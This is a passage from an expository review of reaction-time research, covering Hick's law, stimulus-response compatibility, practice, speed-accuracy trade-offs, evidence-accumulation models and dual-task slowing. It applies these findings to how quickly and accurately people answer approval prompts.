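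When timing an approval step, it helps to examine rare answers separately. If refusals are rare, the average time mostly reflects approvals, even though the possibility of refusal is usually the reason for having the step. In Hyman's simple task, the rare answer took nearly twice as long as the common one.

### What the logarithm does not prove

Hick considered several mechanisms that could make reaction time rise logarithmically with the number of possible signals. In one, the person stores a list of features for each signal and tests them one after another, and each test rules out half of the remaining candidates. Eight lamps would need three tests and sixteen would need four. If each test took about the same time, reaction time would rise by a constant amount per bit.

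A logarithmic relationship does not show that people work this way, however, because quite different processes also produce one. For instance, *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* (2022) obtains the same relationship from a model in which evidence for each alternative builds up until it reaches a threshold.

The analogy between a person and a communication channel also has a mathematical problem, which the psychologist Donald Laming pointed out when he said the idea "will not wash" (quoted in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, 2023). Shannon's theorem sets a lower limit on the average length of messages, and a sender approaches that limit by coding many messages together. In a reaction time experiment the signals come one at a time, so the participant cannot code them together.

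A sender who reports each approval decision separately needs at least one binary digit for it, even though the entropy is only 0.34 bits. By waiting for two decisions, the sender can use a single digit for "both approved", which happens 88 per cent of the time, and two or three digits for the other combinations. This averages 0.59 digits per decision, and longer groups bring the average closer to 0.34. A person who has to answer each request before seeing the next cannot group answers this way. When reaction time falls with entropy, it must therefore be for another reason, most likely that people prepare for what they expect.

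Hick's law is therefore best understood as a description of average reaction times in a certain kind of task. It doesn't establish that the brain has a fixed capacity in bits per second, and the clearest evidence against one comes from tasks in which the slope b changes or disappears.

### Natural and unnatural pairings

Stimulus–response compatibility is how naturally a signal goes with its response. Pressing the button that lights up is highly compatible. Pressing the right-hand button for red and the left-hand button for green is less so, because nothing about red suggests the right side.

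In *Choice and stimulus–response compatibility affect duration of response selection*, Dassonville, Lewis and colleagues (1999) varied compatibility in two ways at once. Eight people used a joystick to move a cursor from the centre of a circle towards one of two, four or eight positions on its edge. In some blocks of trials, the target itself lit up. In others, letters in the centre gave a compass direction, such as NW. People had to move either in the direction shown or 90 degrees anticlockwise from it.

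When the target lit up and people moved straight to it, the number of possible targets had no effect on reaction time. The number had a moderate effect when people had to translate letters into a direction or turn the direction by 90 degrees, and the largest effect when they had to do both. The experimenters interpreted this to mean that, unless the pairing of signals and responses is natural, people search a memorised list of them, which takes longer when the list is longer.

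The mistakes support this. With only two targets and the 90-degree rule, 87.5 per cent of wrong movements went to the position that was correct for the other target. We would expect this from someone who had memorised two answers and picked the wrong one, but not from someone who had mentally rotated the direction too far. With four or eight targets, people seem to have switched to mental rotation, since response times were about the same for both. Rotation by 90 degrees takes roughly 370 ms however many targets there are. The effect of the number of targets on response time therefore depended on how people chose to solve the problem.

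The size of b varies accordingly. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* describes a pilot experiment in which six people aged 25 to 30 pressed a button next to a green light. Each additional bit added 31 ms, close to the average of 27 ms in nine earlier studies. When they had to press the button on the opposite side of the panel, each bit added 68 ms. In Hick's experiment, where people responded to lamps by pressing keys with their fingers, each bit added 156 ms, perhaps because the lamps stood in an irregular circle and the keys followed the layout of two hands.

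In some tasks b is close to zero. Liu and colleagues cite a 1959 experiment by J. Alfred Leonard in which people rested their fingers on keys that could vibrate and pressed whichever one they felt moving. The number of keys made virtually no difference to their reaction time. This exception requires a strong signal. Kveraga and Hughes (2005) note in *Effects of stimulus-response uncertainty on saccades to near-threshold targets* that a later study with weak, slow vibrations found a clear effect of the number of alternatives.

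Reading digits aloud is another task in which reaction time barely increases with the number of alternatives. In *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name*, Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) found that people named digits equally fast however many were possible, up to eight, except that they were faster when they knew in advance which digit they would have to say. In *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing*, Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes (2005) found much the same pattern. People were significantly faster at pointing a joystick at a single known target than at one of two, but increasing the number of targets from two to four or eight added very little time.

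These results separate two delays that Hick's formula combines: the delay from having any choice at all, and the delay from each further alternative. The first matters much more for an approval step, which normally has two answers.

### Eye movements

Saccades, the quick jumps people's eyes make from one thing to another, can be an exception to Hick's law. Kveraga, Boucher and Hughes (2002), in *Saccades operate in violation of Hick's Law*, compared saccades towards a target with saccades away from it and with key presses in which each finger stood for one position. Key presses and saccades away from the target followed Hick's law, but saccades towards the target took the same time however many positions were possible.

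Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2004), in *Smooth pursuit under stimulus-response uncertainty does not follow Hick’s law*, also found that uncertainty had no effect on how soon people's eyes began to follow a moving object. Tracking with a joystick, however, was slower with two choices than with one, but changed little with more than two. *An anti-Hick's effect in monkey and human saccade reaction times* reports that saccades began sooner as the number of possible targets increased.

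A likely reason is that the target's position already specifies the eye movement, so the person does not have to recall which response belongs to which signal. Looking away from a target lacks this direct link, since the person has to suppress the natural movement and work out the opposite position.

Saccades also start later when people must decide where to look. In *Properties of saccades generated as a choice response* (2005), a cue in the centre of the screen specified a colour, and people had to look at the place where they remembered seeing a target of that colour. They had to translate the cue into a location, much as Hick's participants had to translate lamps into keys. *The oculomotor signature of expected surprise* (2022) concludes from earlier work that saccades obey Hick's law when a cue picks one target out of several. Free choice also delays saccades. In *Proximal procrastination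 of saccades* (2025), people who could look at either of two rings started their eye movement about 37 ms later than people who saw only one.

The eye-movement exception is therefore a case of extreme compatibility between stimulus and response. It has little bearing on approvals, because someone can look at a new request very quickly wherever it appears on the screen but still has to answer it.

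### What long practice does

Practice also makes the slope shallower. Liu and colleagues cite Knight and Dagnall, who found that two months of practice reduced it from 73 to 23 ms per bit. In an experiment by Mowbray and Rhoades (1959), people who had practiced for 45,000 trials responded about as fast with four alternatives as with two.

In the most extreme case, an experiment by Robert Seibel, people pressed combinations of keys to match combinations of lights. Five lights give 31 combinations with at least one light on, and ten give 1,023. After more than 75,000 trials, people were almost as fast with 1,023 possible signals as with 31. At Hick's 156 ms per bit, the larger set's additional information, about five bits, should have added almost 800 ms.

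Teichner and Krebs combined 59 studies of choice reactions to visual signals to see how the slope changes with practice. They fitted a straight line for each number of alternatives, relating reaction time to the logarithm of the number of practice trials. The values below come from their equations for two tasks, pressing a key in response to a digit and pressing one in response to a lamp.

| Task | Practice trials | 2 alternatives | 8 alternatives | Increase per bit |
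|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and key | 100 | 527 ms | 1,106 ms | 290 ms |
| Digit and key | 10,000 | 329 ms | 672 ms | 172 ms |
| Lamp and key | 100 | 299 ms | 620 ms | 161 ms |
| Lamp and key | 10,000 | 263 ms | 520 ms | 129 ms |

Practice helps most where the pairing of signal and response is least natural. A person has to translate a digit into a position before pressing, while a lamp already has a position. Teichner and Krebs built their equations without Hick's data, yet the equation for lamps after 8,000 trials came within 30 ms of every one of his averages, a match they call "probably incredibly good luck".

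If the lines for digits continued downwards, the number of alternatives would stop mattering only after more than a million trials. That figure is unreliable because it depends on a 200 ms minimum that Teichner and Krebs chose arbitrarily. They also added 220 ms to all of Seibel's reaction times, which before this adjustment were faster than other people's choices between two alternatives. The individual experiments clearly show that the number of alternatives matters less with practice, but it is unclear where that decline ends.

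Unequal practice also complicates the original experiments. After 8,000 trials, someone has answered each lamp 4,000 times if there are two lamps, but only 800 times if there are ten. Welford suggested that most studies had not controlled for this. Part of the extra reaction time with ten lamps may therefore come from less practice with each lamp, and extended training would reduce that part.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) cites research as showing that Hick's law holds only for unpractised people. This is too strong. Hick had done thousands of trials and Hyman's subjects gave about 15,000 responses each, yet all of them still showed a clear slope. Most people who approve requests will also get much less practice than this with any one type, particularly if the requests keep changing.

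### Repeated signals

People respond faster when a signal is the same as the one before. Dassonville and colleagues found this with all their conditions taken together, and they also found that the number of alternatives affected response time less on repeated trials.

People respond faster to repeated signals, so average reaction time can rise with the number of alternatives just because repeats become less common. In a random sequence, half of the signals are repeats when there are two alternatives, a quarter when there are four, and an eighth when there are eight. Suppose a repeat saves 80 ms and the number of alternatives has no other effect. The average saving is then 40 ms with two alternatives and 10 ms with eight, so the average reaction time rises by 30 ms, or 15 ms per bit.

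Repeats can explain only part of Hick's law, since the number of alternatives still had a significant effect when Dassonville and colleagues analysed repeated trials on their own. But repeats may explain some of the shallow slopes in easy tasks, and they help explain why a person who has just approved several similar requests answers the next one faster.

### Very large sets

Most of the evidence for a straight line comes from tasks with 1 to about 4 bits, or 2 to 16 equally likely alternatives. Beyond this range, Hick's formula usually overestimates reaction time. With 1,000 alternatives, it gives about 1.55 seconds, but Fitts and Posner state in a textbook cited by Liu and colleagues that reaction time seldom exceeds one second, whatever the number of possible signals.

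Irwin Pollack found that when people named words, reaction time rose in a straight line with the amount of information, up to about 10 bits. The range over which the law holds depends on the task, so a slope measured with ten lamps is a poor guide to a task with thousands of possibilities.

Sets of alternatives with internal structure are another problem for Hick's law. The formula uses only the number and probability of the alternatives, so it treats eight unrelated shapes the same as eight that fall neatly into two groups. In *A Context-Sensitive Alternative to Hick's Law of Choice Reaction Times*, Vigo, Doan and colleagues (2023) argue that the law predicts decision times poorly for structured sets. They propose a more general law based on how hard the categories are to learn and grasp, and Hick's law is the special case where the set has no such structure. Requests for approval almost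 always have structure, since many are variations on a few familiar kinds.

### Whether the slope is a limit

The slope b varies widely with the task and with training. It ranges from about 290 ms per bit for novices pressing keys in response to digits to nearly zero for reading digits aloud, and training can lower it from 73 to 23 ms per bit in the same people in two months. A fixed limit on how fast people process information would not vary this much, so b instead measures how much work it takes to get from a particular signal to its response.

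Unfamiliarity accounts for much of this work, but probably not all of it. Morin and Forrin tested whether natural pairings are simply well-practised ones by asking children in the first and third grades to name numerals. If so, the older children, who had had more practice, should have had a shallower slope, but both groups had a slope of nearly zero. The experiment does not settle the question, because results varied a great deal from child to child and even first-graders have named many numerals. The joystick results also hint that practice is not the whole explanation. People who had to turn the direction by 90 degrees became 145 ms faster between their first and last ten correct trials, while people who moved in the direction shown averaged 495 ms in both sets of trials.

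Training and design can therefore change the slope. The extra time for having a choice at all is harder to remove. It remained when people named digits, which they had practised since childhood, and when they pointed a joystick at a lit target. Only eye movements towards a target showed no such delay. Designers can realistically hope to add a third or fourth answer with almost no extra delay, but going from one answer to two will still slow people down.

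### How age affects choice

Age slows choices much more than simple reactions. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) gave 1,466 adults in Rotorua a second test on the same day as the simple reaction test. A letter appeared to the left or right of the centre of the screen. Participants pressed one mouse button for a blue P, which came up on 40 per cent of trials, and the other button for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F, so they had to combine colour and shape before answering. The test sped up after correct answers and slowed down after errors.

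The average choice reaction time was 550 ms, with averages of 472 ms for people aged 18 to 24 and 590 ms for those aged 59 to 65. It rose by 2.8 ms per year of age, about five times the 0.55 ms per year for simple reactions in the same population. In a second group of 178 Californians, the increase was 1.9 ms per year, possibly because the older people in this group, who were unusually well educated, put more emphasis on speed.

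To find where the slowing with age occurs, Woods and colleagues subtracted each person's simple reaction time from their choice reaction time. This left an average of 319 ms for telling the letters apart and selecting a button. About 80 per cent of the difference between the youngest and oldest groups came from this stage, and another 16 per cent came from slower button presses. People took about 47 ms longer to reject a letter that shared its colour or shape with the blue P than one that shared neither, and this extra time did not increase with age. The researchers conclude that older people mainly need longer to integrate the features and select a response. Their method has a weakness common to all subtraction since Donders, which is that it assumes adding a choice does not change the time the other stages take.

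The test also shows that the number of answers does little to determine response time. There were only two buttons, and a split of 40 to 60 per cent carries 0.97 bits of information. Hyman's subject G.C. would have needed about 360 ms to respond to that much information. The people in New Zealand took 550 ms, only 18 ms of which came from their equipment. They had less practice than G.C., and their signals were harder to classify. An approval that depends on two features of a request, such as who is asking and what for, is more like the letter task than like Hyman's lamp task.

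### The dispute over menus and buttons

Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell introduced Hick's law to computer interface design in the early 1980s, describing it as the time a person takes to decide among n choices. Many design guides have since used it to justify offering fewer choices and sorting them into categories. *Universal Principles of Design*, a widely used handbook, recommends that designers learn its implications.

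Liu and colleagues argue that the law does not support this advice. They consider a website that offers 32 cars. If Hick's law applied, choosing from one page would take a + 5b, since log₂ 32 = 5. If the designer sorted the cars into four categories of eight, the visitor would choose a category and then a car, which would take (a + 2b) + (a + 3b) = 2a + 5b. The number of bits stays the same, but the visitor has to react twice. If the designer distributed the cars over four pages at random, the visitor would look through two and a half pages on average, which would take 2.5a + 7.5b.

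With a = 200 ms and b = 150 ms, the single page takes 950 ms, the categories 1,150 ms and the random pages 1,625 ms. Hick's law therefore predicts that people choose fastest when everything is shown at once, although design guides cite it to recommend the opposite.

Categories do often help in practice, because they leave a visitor less to search through, but Hick did not measure search. When a visitor has to look at the cars one after another, the time needed rises in proportion to the number of cars. If each car takes 50 ms to check and each page adds 200 ms, going through all 32 takes 1,800 ms. Checking four categories and then eight cars takes 400 + 600 = 1,000 ms. Finding a logarithm in the data is also not enough to show that Hick's law is at work. People find a name in an alphabetical list in logarithmic time because they can skip large parts of it.

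Liu and colleagues also believe that the slope is too small to matter in most interfaces, because people usually respond to the thing they see. They reanalysed two experiments in which the computer highlighted a command and people moved a finger or mouse pointer to it. The time before the movement began rose by 4 to 32 ms per bit, so going from two commands to eight would add between 8 and 64 ms. Liu and colleagues suggest that designers can usually treat reaction time as constant.

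Other researchers have continued to use the law, including Andy Cockburn and colleagues, who built it into a 2007 model of how people choose an item from a menu they already know. Liu and colleagues object that such decisions differ from reactions to a signal. This is fair, but it also limits their own evidence. A highlighted command removes any doubt about which command to choose, so the slopes of 4 to 32 ms do not show that choosing takes constant time when people have to work out for themselves which command they want.

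Liu and colleagues have the better argument about the design advice, because the arithmetic follows directly from the formula. It is still unclear whether a law of this form describes experts choosing from a familiar menu.

An approval prompt with two buttons has too few options to group into categories, and a third button, such as one to postpone the decision, would add only about 65 ms by Hick's formula. It is more useful to get the arrangement of the buttons right. In the letter test, the Californians answered 33 ms faster when the letter appeared on the same side as the correct button, and they were right 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when it appeared on the other side. If a prompt swaps the positions of "approve" and "refuse" from one request to the next, people can't rely on the positions they have learned, and they are likely to respond more slowly and make more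 errors.

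## Answering sooner at the price of errors

Most of the reaction times so far come from people who were trying to answer correctly. People can answer sooner if they accept more errors, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A choice therefore has no single minimum time. Each choice has a curve that relates accuracy to response time, and the minimum depends on how many errors are acceptable.

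### Hick's hurried choices

In Hick's second experiment, in which he and another person hurried on purpose, 70 per cent of the responses to the ten lamps were wrong in one run. To compare hurried runs with careful ones, Hick calculated how much information the responses gave about which lamp had lit. Someone who is right half the time with ten lamps is still doing much better than chance. Usher, Olami and McClelland (2002), in *Hick's Law in a Stochastic Race Model with Speed–Accuracy Tradeoff*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which all n signals are equally likely and errors fall evenly on the wrong answers:

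I = log₂ n + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(n − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of correct responses. With ten lamps, the formula gives these values:

| Errors | Information gained |
|---|---|
| None | 3.32 bits |
| 10 per cent | 2.54 bits |
| 30 per cent | 1.49 bits |
| 50 per cent | 0.74 bits |
| 70 per cent | 0.22 bits |

The first few errors lose the most information. A person who gets one response in ten wrong has already lost almost a quarter of the total.

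Hick found that the information people gained fell roughly in proportion to the time saved. He concluded that people gain information at a steady rate of about five bits per second while preparing a response. At that rate, accepting errors in 10 per cent of responses would save about 160 ms.

However, response time can't stay proportional to the information gained as that information approaches zero. Someone who presses a random key as soon as any lamp lights learns nothing about which lamp it was, but still needs about 200 ms, the time for a simple reaction.

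### Collecting evidence until there is enough

The usual explanation of the trade-off is that people collect evidence until they have enough to answer. Many experiments on this use a cloud of dots, some drifting left or right and the rest moving at random. At any instant, the random dots may suggest the wrong direction, but over time their movements tend to cancel out, leaving the steady drift. According to *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* (Shadlen and Gold, 2004), the brain can take hundreds of milliseconds to accumulate and interpret such signals.

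The drift-diffusion model describes this process with a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for "right" raises the total and evidence for "left" lowers it. The person answers "right" when the total reaches an upper threshold and "left" when it reaches a lower one.

Suppose the dots are drifting right, and the first five pieces of evidence are −1, +1, +1, +1 and +1. A person with thresholds at +1 and −1 wrongly answers "left" after the first piece. A person with thresholds at +3 and −3 sees the total go from −1 to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and correctly answers "right" after the fifth. The higher threshold protects against a misleading start but takes five times as long.

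In the full model, evidence arrives continuously. The drift A is the average rate at which the total moves towards the correct answer, c measures the noise, and the thresholds are at +z and −z. If the total starts halfway between them, then

Error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²))

Mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) gives more general formulas, which also cover a total that starts closer to one threshold, as it might when a person expects one of the answers.

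The table shows the results for A = 2 and c = 1, with time in seconds. The last column adds 0.3 seconds for seeing the signal and making the movement.

| Threshold z | Errors | Mean decision time | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27 per cent | 0.06 s | 0.36 s |
| 0.5 | 12 per cent | 0.19 s | 0.49 s |
| 1 | 1.8 per cent | 0.48 s | 0.78 s |
| 1.5 | 0.2 per cent | 0.75 s | 1.05 s |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.29 seconds and prevents about ten errors per hundred decisions. Raising it again to 1.5 adds almost as much time but prevents fewer than two more errors per hundred. Higher thresholds make errors rarer but never eliminate them.

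Halving the strength of the evidence makes a decision take four times as long at the same accuracy. If the drift falls from 2 to 1, the threshold has to double from 0.5 to 1 to keep errors at 12 per cent. The total then has twice as far to go and moves at half the speed, so the mean decision time rises from 0.19 to 0.76 seconds.

### Choosing a threshold

In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues examined six models of choices between two alternatives and showed that all but one reduce to the drift-diffusion model under suitable conditions. For a given accuracy, no other procedure is faster on average than this model. They also proved that there is always a trade-off between speed and accuracy that gives the most correct answers in a given time.

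For example, suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error loses none, and each trial takes one second plus the decision time. With A = 2 and c = 1, a person earns about 44 points per minute with a threshold of 0.5 and about 40 with a threshold of 1. The person earns the most with a threshold just below 0.5, which gives an error rate of about 12 per cent.

If each error loses 20 points, the best threshold rises to about 1.4. The person then errs on fewer than 0.5% of trials and takes about 0.7 seconds to decide. The right speed therefore depends on the penalty for errors, and a person who has to permit or refuse something may not know that penalty.

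Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) found that the model accounted for both response times and accuracy when they varied the strength of the signal and told people to emphasise speed or accuracy. The model also explains Piéron's law, the finding that reaction times fall as signals get stronger, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A stronger signal shortens only the decision, so the time needed for seeing and moving remains.

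A good fit does not prove that people accumulate evidence, though. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* reports that strategies without accumulation, such as waiting for one sufficiently convincing moment and ignoring everything before it, can produce several of the patterns researchers had taken as signs of accumulation. The study then used a moving-dot task designed to distinguish these strategies from accumulation, and confirmed prolonged accumulation in all but one participant.

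### How a race produces Hick's law

With more than two alternatives, each can have its own running total, or accumulator. In the model by Usher and colleagues, the first accumulator to reach a threshold h determines the answer. The accumulator for the correct answer rises at an average rate of 1, while the others have an average rate of 0 and can reach the threshold only through noise.

Each additional alternative is another accumulator that might win by chance. With two alternatives and a threshold of 4.4, the model answers correctly about 96 per cent of the time. With ten alternatives and the same threshold, the approximate formula in the paper gives only about 72 per cent. To remain as accurate as before, the person has to raise the threshold. Usher and colleagues found that

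h = 2.4 + 2 log₂ n

keeps accuracy close to 96 per cent for two to ten alternatives. The mean decision time in the model is almost equal to h, so each doubling of the number of alternatives adds the same amount of time, as Hick's law requires.

The logarithm appears because each fixed increase in the threshold divides the chance that a particular wrong accumulator wins by roughly the same factor. Doubling the number of wrong accumulators roughly doubles the chance that one of them wins, so a fixed increase in the threshold is enough to offset each doubling.

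This explanation requires people to keep their accuracy constant, which Hick's procedure encouraged. In his first experiment, he repeated blocks with each number of lamps until he completed one without errors, then used the results of the next block. The model also agrees with his second experiment, because if the race is interrupted early and the leading accumulator determines the answer, the information gained at first rises roughly linearly with time.

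The race may also help explain why the slope of Hick's law varies so much between tasks. Accuracy in the model depends on the threshold multiplied by the drift. If the drift doubles, half the threshold gives the same accuracy, and the correct accumulator reaches it in a quarter of the time. The time added by each doubling of the alternatives also falls to a quarter. A lit button might therefore produce a shallow slope by providing very strong evidence for the correct response. Usher and colleagues kept the drift constant, so they did not test this extension of their argument. They also assumed that all wrong answers are equally easy to tell from the right one, which is unlikely for adjacent lamps.

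### Movements that are ready before they start

In ordinary experiments, people decide when to respond. In a forced-response experiment, they must respond at a set moment, and the experimenter varies how long before that moment the signal appears. Plotting accuracy against this interval directly gives the curve relating accuracy to the time available.

Haith, Pakpoor and Krakauer published an experiment of this kind in 2016 and later defended it against a critic in *Response to Weinberg Journal Club*. Ten people moved a cursor from the centre of a display towards one of eight targets. When they could start as soon as they saw the target, their average reaction time was 212 ms. In the forced condition, they heard four evenly spaced tones and had to start moving on the fourth. The target appeared at a random moment up to 300 ms before that tone. On some trials no target appeared, which discouraged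 people from waiting for one.

On average, people had an accurate movement ready about 130 ms after the target appeared. When they were free to choose when to start, they started 78 ms later than they needed to, which was more than a third of their reaction time.

People might have cheated by guessing a target and starting late whenever the guess was wrong, which would make them look ready earlier than they were. The researchers checked this by looking at which way people moved when they had to guess. These guesses favoured certain targets, and the preference disappeared once people had seen where the real target was. It disappeared at 129 ms on average, almost the same as the original estimate of 132 ms for the pooled data.

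Haith and colleagues think people wait because they cannot time the start of a movement precisely. Both preparation time and starting time vary from trial to trial. Someone who aimed to start at the moment they are ready on average would often start too early and move in the wrong direction, so aiming to start later prevents errors.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave people shorter and shorter deadlines, down to 186 ms. Average reaction time fell to 146 ms, but errors rose from 3 to 24 per cent, mostly because people started very early more often. The time they needed to prepare the movement barely changed. Habit may also contribute to the delay, as *Reaction times can reflect habits rather than computations* argues.

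### How much viewing time a choice needs

Reaching towards a visible target is an unusually natural response. *Quick thinking* (Drugowitsch and Pouget, 2010) describes an experiment by Terrence Stanford and colleagues in which the correct response depended on colour. Monkeys looked at a red or green dot between two yellow ones. When the central dot disappeared, they had to move their eyes immediately to one of the yellow dots. Between 50 and 250 ms later, one yellow dot turned red and the other green, and the correct choice was the one that matched the central dot's colour.

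The monkeys had to start planning an eye movement before they knew which one was correct. Their viewing time is the reaction time minus the delay before the colours appeared. If a monkey's eyes move after 250 ms and the colours appear after 200 ms, it has seen them for only 50 ms and is guessing. If the colours appear after 50 ms, it has seen them for 200 ms and is usually right.

Accuracy rose from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 75 per cent within 30 to 50 ms. This interval measures only how quickly accuracy improves once the colours begin to affect the choice. It leaves out the time before that, so it does not show that a perceptual decision takes 30 ms, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task reveals multiple contributions* (Salinas, Scerra and colleagues, 2014) reports that two monkeys needed 134 and 157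 ms of viewing time to get halfway from chance to their best accuracy.

The cause of the errors is also uncertain. In Stanford and colleagues' model, the colours provide perfectly clear evidence, and errors occur because a movement plan that is already close to its threshold can't slow down in time. Drugowitsch and Pouget point out that recordings from the monkeys' brains showed almost instant changes when the colours appeared, with no sign of such inertia. They suggest that a model with noisy evidence might fit the results just as well.

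In *The Silent Period of Evidence Integration in Fast Decision Making*, Rüter, Sprekeler and colleagues (2013) adapted the task for three people, who pressed a button to report whether the lower of two short vertical lines was to the left or right of the upper one. They performed at chance until they had seen the lines for about 250 ms, then reached 75 per cent correct with only another 63 ms, so they needed over 300 ms of viewing to reach that accuracy.

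The researchers then showed one pair of lines for 80 ms, followed immediately by a pair offset in the opposite direction. If people decided within 63 ms, the first pair should have determined their answers, but the second pair had more influence. Rüter and colleagues conclude that the brain combines evidence for more than 80 ms before the final stage of the decision, and that this hidden period falls within the flat part of the curve. They acknowledge that two conflicting signals might involve processes that a single signal does not.

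More viewing time can even make answers temporarily worse. In *Voluntary and involuntary contributions to perceptually guided saccadic choices* (Salinas, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019), six people had to look away from a bright cue. With less than 90 ms of viewing time, they performed at chance. Between about 100 and 140 ms, the cue drew their eyes so strongly that they were almost always wrong. Accuracy then rose from 25 to 75 per cent over only 18 ms of added viewing time, and with longer viewing everyone got at least 97 per cent right. A badly timed deadline can therefore make people do worse than chance, at least when the natural response is the wrong one.

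### Recognising animals in photographs

People can also categorise complex pictures quickly. In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Simon Thorpe, Fize and Marlot showed 15 people photographs they had never seen before, each for only 20 ms. The task was go/no-go: people responded only if the photograph contained an animal. They were right about 94 per cent of the time, with a typical reaction time of 445 ms. Electrical activity over the front of the brain began to differ between photographs with and without animals about 150 ms after a photograph appeared.

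The 20 ms is how long the picture stayed on the screen, and the brain keeps processing a picture after it disappears. Even the 150 ms may be too short for recognition. Johnson and Olshausen found in 2003 that simple visual differences between sets of pictures can produce an early difference in brain activity. The activity that varied with people's reaction times began later, between 150 and 300 ms.

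Eye movements give more direct evidence of speed. Kirchner and Thorpe (2006) showed people two photographs side by side and asked them to look at the one with an animal. The fastest eye movements that were reliably correct began after only 120 ms. Most took longer, and people knew before the pictures appeared which familiar category to look for. They did not need to identify the animal or work out what it was doing.

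### Why harder judgements gain less from hurrying

The 78 ms of spare time that Haith and colleagues found comes after the movement is ready. Weinberg objected that people take longer over difficult tasks, so the start of a movement must depend on how far its preparation has progressed. Haith and colleagues replied that this confuses preparing a movement with making a decision. They argue that people can take as long as they need over a hard decision, while the brain keeps ready a movement that fits whichever answer currently seems best.

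They also cite an earlier study by Resulaj and colleagues that compared decisions under similar free and forced conditions. The part of the response time not spent deciding was 82 ms longer when people could respond freely. If this extra time is about 80 ms however hard the decision is, removing it would shorten a reaching reaction by more than a third but a five-second judgement by less than 2 per cent.

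Working out which movement to make takes longer than preparing it. People typically react in 200 to 250 ms when reaching for a visible target, but often take 500 to 700 ms when they first have to translate letters into a movement (Haith and Bestmann, 2018, *Preparation of Movement*).

In *Dissociable cognitive strategies for sensorimotor learning*, McDougle and Taylor (2019) controlled how long people could prepare before they had to move. People had to aim 90 degrees away from a target that could appear in any of 12 places. With less than about 150 ms to prepare, they moved in random directions. With slightly more time, they aimed close to the target, and with more time still, their aim gradually shifted towards the correct direction. They seem to have rotated the direction mentally and acted on however much of the rotation they had completed. When there were only two possible targets, people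 could memorise the answers, and when hurried they chose between complete movements instead of stopping partway through a rotation.

Expectations also have more influence on hurried responses. In an experiment by Marinovic, Poh and colleagues (2017), *Action history influences subsequent movement via two distinct processes*, people pushed towards targets that usually appeared in roughly the same direction. When a target appeared elsewhere and they had only 150 ms to prepare, they pushed partly towards the usual direction, and the error was larger when the target was further from that direction. With 500 ms to prepare, the error was small or absent. A similar bias in approvals would favour the usual answer. Half a second is enough to correct the aim of a push, but it may be far too little to reconsider a request.

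## Two decisions in quick succession

Most reaction time experiments let people finish one response before the next signal comes. To study what happens when signals come closer together, psychologists give people two overlapping tasks. For example, a person hears a high or low tone and presses one of two keys with the left hand. Shortly after the tone, a letter appears, and the person presses one of two keys with the right hand. The experimenter varies the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the interval between the onsets of the two signals, and measures each reaction time from its own signal.

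The first response usually takes about as long as normal, but the second becomes slower as the SOA gets shorter. Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period. Hirsch, Koch and Bock (2026), in *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts*, measured it in 44 people who classified digits as odd or even and letters as vowels or consonants:

| SOA | First reaction time | Second reaction time |
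|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,063 ms | 1,425 ms |
| 450 ms | 1,011 ms | 1,194 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 975 ms | 964 ms |
| 2,000 ms | 967 ms | 849 ms |

On a graph of the second reaction time against the SOA, the slope often approaches −1 when the signals are close together. At a slope of −1, showing the second signal 10 ms sooner adds 10 ms to the reaction time, so the response comes at the same moment as before.

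### From Telford to Pashler

The psychologist C. W. Telford was apparently the first to report the effect, in 1931. He named it after the refractory period of nerve cells, the short time after firing in which a cell will not respond to a normal stimulus. The comparison is loose, because a person still responds, but late.

Telford used simple reactions, and most early experiments required two hand movements, sometimes with the same finger, so the delay may have come from one movement interfering with the other. Kenneth Craik hinted in 1947 that the delay arose in choosing the response, and A. T. Welford argued for this in 1952. In 1963 Creamer and Borger separately found the effect in choice tasks that paired a visual signal with an auditory one.

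In *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, Pashler (1994) reviewed studies that found the delay when people responded with a hand and their eyes, a hand and their voice, a hand and a foot, or their voice and a foot. Since these pairs share neither a sense organ nor a set of muscles, the delay most likely arises between perception and movement.

### The central bottleneck model

According to the central bottleneck model, people can perceive one signal while they respond to another, but they can select only one response at a time. Let A be the time a task needs for perception, B for response selection and C for execution, with 1 and 2 marking the two tasks.

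Counting from the first signal, the person finishes selecting the first response at A₁ + B₁ and finishes perceiving the second signal at SOA + A₂. Selection of the second response starts at whichever of these moments comes later, and the response follows after another B₂ + C₂. Because the second reaction time runs from the second signal, the SOA has to come off the total:

RT₂ = max(A₁ + B₁, SOA + A₂) + B₂ + C₂ − SOA

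Suppose each task needs 100 ms for perception, 200 ms for selection and 100 ms for execution. Either task alone takes 400 ms. Together they give these times:

| SOA | First selection ends | Second signal perceived | Second response, counted from the first signal | Second reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 300 ms | 100 ms | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| 50 ms | 300 ms | 150 ms | 600 ms | 550 ms |
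| 100 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms | 600 ms | 500 ms |
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms | 600 ms | 400 ms |
| 300 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | 700 ms | 400 ms |

Up to an SOA of 200 ms, the second response always comes 600 ms after the first signal, which produces the slope of −1. From 200 ms onward the second response is not delayed, even though a second signal at 200 ms still appears before the first response, which comes at 400 ms.

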